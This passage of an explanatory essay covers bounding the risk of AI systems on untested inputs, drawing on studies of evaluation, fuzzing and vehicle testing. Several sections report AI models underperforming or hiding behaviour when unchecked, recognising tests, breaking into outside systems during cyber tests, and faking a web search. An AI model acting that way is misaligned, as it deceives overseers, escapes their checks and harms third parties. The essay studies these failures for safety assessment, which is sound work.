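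But their estimates omit the types that matter most for the full-loss bound. They estimate a type's probability as its share of the sample, so a type with no examples gets zero. The board avoids this by counting types among unlabelled examination problems.

Some hard problems don't need a human marker. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it can confirm a proof that nobody on the board could have found. If the checker rejects a proof, or the model doesn't produce one, the board can keep counting that problem as wrong. Suppose the checker accepts the model's proofs for 60% of level 4 and 40% of level 5. That would remove 18 + 8 = 26 points from the charge and lower the upper limit to 27.8%, with no assumption about the remaining problems. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original question,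 because a model that translates the questions itself could end up proving something easier. Many tasks, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, have no formal statement to prove.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) tests another way to save labels, in which a cheap automatic grader marks everything and a trusted grader rechecks a random sample. Showing that the chance of a new kind of failure in an AI coding session was below 10% took 3,045 trusted labels on average without the cheap grader and 896 with it, but using the cheap grader raised the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. The trusted labels in this experiment came from a language model too. The method requires every real failure to have some chance of a trusted check, so it can't replace the missing markers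 at level 5.

### Choosing between options

Conferences often assign papers to reviewers using a score that combines reviewers' bids with the similarity between each paper and the reviewer's past work. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked whether weighting bids and similarity differently would have matched papers with more expert reviewers. They studied TPDP, a 2021 workshop on privacy with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and AAAI 2022, a large AI conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers.

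Both venues had partly randomised their assignments to deter fraud, so their records include many reviewer-paper pairs that other weights would have favoured. Other weights would also have produced some pairs that had no chance of occurring under the actual assignment. Reviewers rated their own expertise on a fixed scale, from 1 to 4 at TPDP and from 0 to 5 at AAAI, so Saveski and colleagues could fill in the missing ratings for these pairs with the lowest possible value and then with the highest, as in the full-loss bound.

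| Venue | Change to the score | Worst-case intervals alone | With monotonicity or smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPDP | Text similarity weighted 0 to 0.75 (actual weight 0.5) | No clear difference | Similar expertise |
| TPDP | Text similarity weighted 0.75 to 0.9 | Higher expertise | Not needed |
| TPDP | Text similarity weighted above 0.9 | Wide | Still wide |
| AAAI | Text similarity weighted 0.25 or less (actual weight 0.75) | Uninformative | Probably lower expertise |
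| AAAI | More weight on positive bids | Uninformative | Slightly higher expertise |

So the worst-case intervals settled one comparison at the workshop and neither of these two at the conference. They succeeded where the new weights would mostly have chosen pairs that the old system could also have chosen, and the difference in expertise was larger than the few missing pairs could cancel. Above a weight of 0.9, too many of the pairs were new. (The ratings are also only what reviewers said about their own expertise, which may differ from the quality of their reviews.)

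An operator of AI systems can create overlap in the same way, by sending a random share of every type of request to each of its models. If someone later proposes a new rule for choosing between the models, the operator will have records of how each one did on every type. This doesn't help at level 5, where the board could collect answers from both models and still not know which were right.

Ranking models by their full-loss bounds can favor a much worse model. Suppose one model's errors at levels 1 to 3 contribute 3.0 points and it fails every problem at the uncovered levels 4 and 5, while another's errors contribute 3.8 points and it solves every problem at those two levels. The first model has a slightly lower bound, 53.0% compared with 53.8%, but its actual risk is 53.0% and the second's is 3.8%. Comparing the two models' answers problem by problem would at least prevent this mistake.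 They disagree on all the uncovered problems, which could shift the comparison by 50 points either way, so the board would see that it can't choose between them using its labels.

### Why every uncovered answer might be wrong

One argument for assigning full loss to every uncovered problem is that failures may be *correlated*, meaning that one flaw causes many of them at once. Doing so can still look excessive, because models got many uncovered problems right in the experiments on problems with hidden answer keys.

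Suppose an expert believes that the model has a 20% chance of failing each of 500 uncovered problems. If the failures are independent, the model will almost certainly get between 15% and 25% of them wrong. But the 20% could instead be the expert's estimate of the chance that a single shared flaw, such as a misunderstood convention, makes every answer wrong. The expected error rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second the model has a 20% chance of failing all 500 problems. Success on other benchmarks makes a shared flaw less likely only if the flaw would have shown up there.

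Failures could also be strategic. A model might do badly on purpose, or give answers that serve some aim of its own, only when it predicts that nobody can check its work. Every benchmark with an answer key would then miss the failure, because the model would answer well on questions that can be checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, in which case passing a test could be a sign of deception.

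Models can often recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Inputs that don't look like tests therefore make up about 95% of real use but at most 1.1% of the traditional tests. If we describe inputs only by whether they look like tests, the density ratio for those that don't is at least 86, and q is about 95% for a set of tests that contains none of them.

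A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. But an overseer who assumes that it behaves the same outside tests is making an assumption about the uncovered region, and a deceptive model would violate that assumption.

Williams and colleagues reduce the problem by taking the openings of real conversations and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 then showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. This makes the inputs more realistic, but someone still has to grade the replies. The researchers note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

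### The cost of assuming the worst

An excellent model and a useless one could both have a bound of 53.8%. The bound also assigns full loss to every uncovered problem, whether it is one step beyond the labelled range or a research question unlike anything in that range. In the chain problems, however, Llama 3.2 1B made far more errors well beyond the training range than one step past it. Doubling a model's accuracy at level 5 would not lower its bound unless somebody could mark the answers.

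Declining every uncovered problem also has drawbacks. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out that an automated vehicle that assumes the worst because it can't anticipate which hazards are likely would constantly make emergency stops.

The alternative to the model may also be worse than it looks. Suppose the board would otherwise give levels 4 and 5 to experts who get 40% of them wrong, like the physicists in the study that Hase and colleagues cite. The experts' errors would add 20 points of risk, while the model would add between 0 and 50. Counting 50 points against the model while treating the experts as perfect would be unfair. The board may not know the experts' error rate either, since nobody has trusted answers to compare theirs with.

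A board that has to choose anyway can use the interval to find the error rate at which its decision would change. Here, the model is the better choice if it gets fewer than 40% of the hard problems wrong. The labels aren't enough to tell whether it does, but the specialists now have a figure to test.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

So far, every wrong answer has had the same loss. Suppose instead that an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and the worst possible mistake has a loss of a million. M is then a million, and even an uncovered mass of 1% adds 10,000 to the bound on average loss per problem. For the uncovered mass to add less than 1, the equivalent of one ordinary mistake per problem, q would have to be less than one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million target problems, none of them uncovered. If people can't agree on a figure for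 the worst outcome, they have no M to use in the bound.

Setting M to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but hides how severe a failure can be. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three in which a model had broken into a real outside organisation's systems. That is about two per 100,000 records, a low rate that doesn't reflect how much harm a single break-in can do. The scan also missed a group of records that turned out to involve internet access, including a fourth break-in.

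*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that when losses have a long tail, the average is the wrong thing to measure. It compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators require several independent layers of protection and continuous checks on the assumptions behind the safety argument, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

An overseer can use Manski's remedy for losses without a cap and bound the probability of a catastrophe instead of the average loss. This avoids having to assign a loss value to a catastrophe, but the bound still includes q, the probability that a request falls outside the training support. So q has to be tiny, and how tiny depends on how often the system is used. If q is one in a million and people send the system a million requests a day, it will receive an average of one request a day from outside the training support.

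Even in the covered region, testing may not be enough. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of producing this failure. If the simulation found nothing, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

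For catastrophic risks, the list of uncovered types is more useful than the total. The board could require human approval for those types, or limit what the system can do when it encounters one.

### What AI developers publish

No AI developer appears to have published a risk estimate that counts every untested input as a failure. Developers' risk reports and *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) mostly rely on reasoning about why serious failures are unlikely.

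*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic based its argument about sabotage on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and an assessment of the models' behaviour. By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

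The August report contains something like an uncovered region. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and treats harm by any other route as a separate part of the risk. It rates this part low because it thought carefully about possible pathways and believes the list is sufficient. A full-loss bound would count every unlisted route as ending in disaster regardless of that argument, which would make the total useless. But the argument depends on people's ability to think of everything important.

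Outsiders can check such reasoning. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, did so when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviewers could still reasonably disagree about whether a risk is low or very low. They could also disagree about how to sort inputs into types, but once they agreed on the types, they would calculate the same q from the same data.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, made before they looked at the results from real use. Across these predictions and reconstructed forecasts for two earlier models, most were within a factor of two to five of the rate in use. The researchers describe them as estimates for the kind of traffic they sampled, and warn against relying on them if a model gains new abilities to act. The estimates therefore add no loss for kinds of requests that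 nobody has sent yet.

Their largest error came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and had little to do with unfamiliar requests. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. A full-loss bound that described problems only by their text would not have accounted for this error either, because the requests were covered. The description would also have to include the tools and settings under which the model works.

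Guidance on writing safety cases also recognises that testing is incomplete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that developers can't list every hazard of an AI system in advance, and recommends expressing the remaining uncertainty statistically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist with questions such as whether the developer has considered how the system might interact with other technologies. A developer could answer such a question by reporting q for a stated list of conditions, even without using q to bound the risk.

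### Software testing and automated driving

The closest analogue of the full-loss bound in another safety field comes from software security. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find flaws. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey. The Good-Turing formula then estimates the chance that the next input will produce a behaviour not yet seen.

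If the tester can recognise flaws and has found none, any input that exposes one must produce a new behaviour. The chance that the next input exposes a flaw is therefore at most the chance that it produces a new behaviour, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also explains. This is the full-loss bound with no errors in the covered region, because it counts every new behaviour as a flaw even though most are probably harmless. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate.

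In fuzzing, though, the source and the target are the same, because the same generator produces every input. The result doesn't limit what an attacker could find by choosing inputs deliberately. The problem is also easier than the board's, since a tester can see when a program crashes.

Li and colleagues adapt the species approach to AI systems and count only new failures, so harmless new behaviour doesn't raise their limit. They allow the test tasks to differ from real use as long as the density ratio is known and has a maximum. A tester can guarantee a maximum by drawing some of the tests from real use. If one test in ten is drawn this way, the ratio can't exceed ten. But the tester then has to recognise failures on whatever real users ask, including hard requests.

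*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a different cautious approach, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states a few beliefs about the vehicle's failure rate, and the method finds the probability distribution that fits those beliefs but gives the least confidence in the vehicle after testing. This assumes the worst about whatever the assessor didn't specify, but it doesn't assume that the vehicle fails in every untested condition.

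Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. They say that assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter driving scenarios then count as much as about 120 summer ones. If there are also 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9% that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Further winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the two seasons are comparable.

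The board can't make this argument, because it is moving from easy problems to hard ones and has no reason to think the hard ones are safer. It could use labels from level 5 to support a claim about level 4, but not the reverse.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which operators start small and expand as the vehicles accumulate driving without failures. Operators can learn from that driving because people notice crashes. If the board introduced its model gradually at level 5, wrong answers might go unnoticed, and years of apparently successful use would provide no labels.
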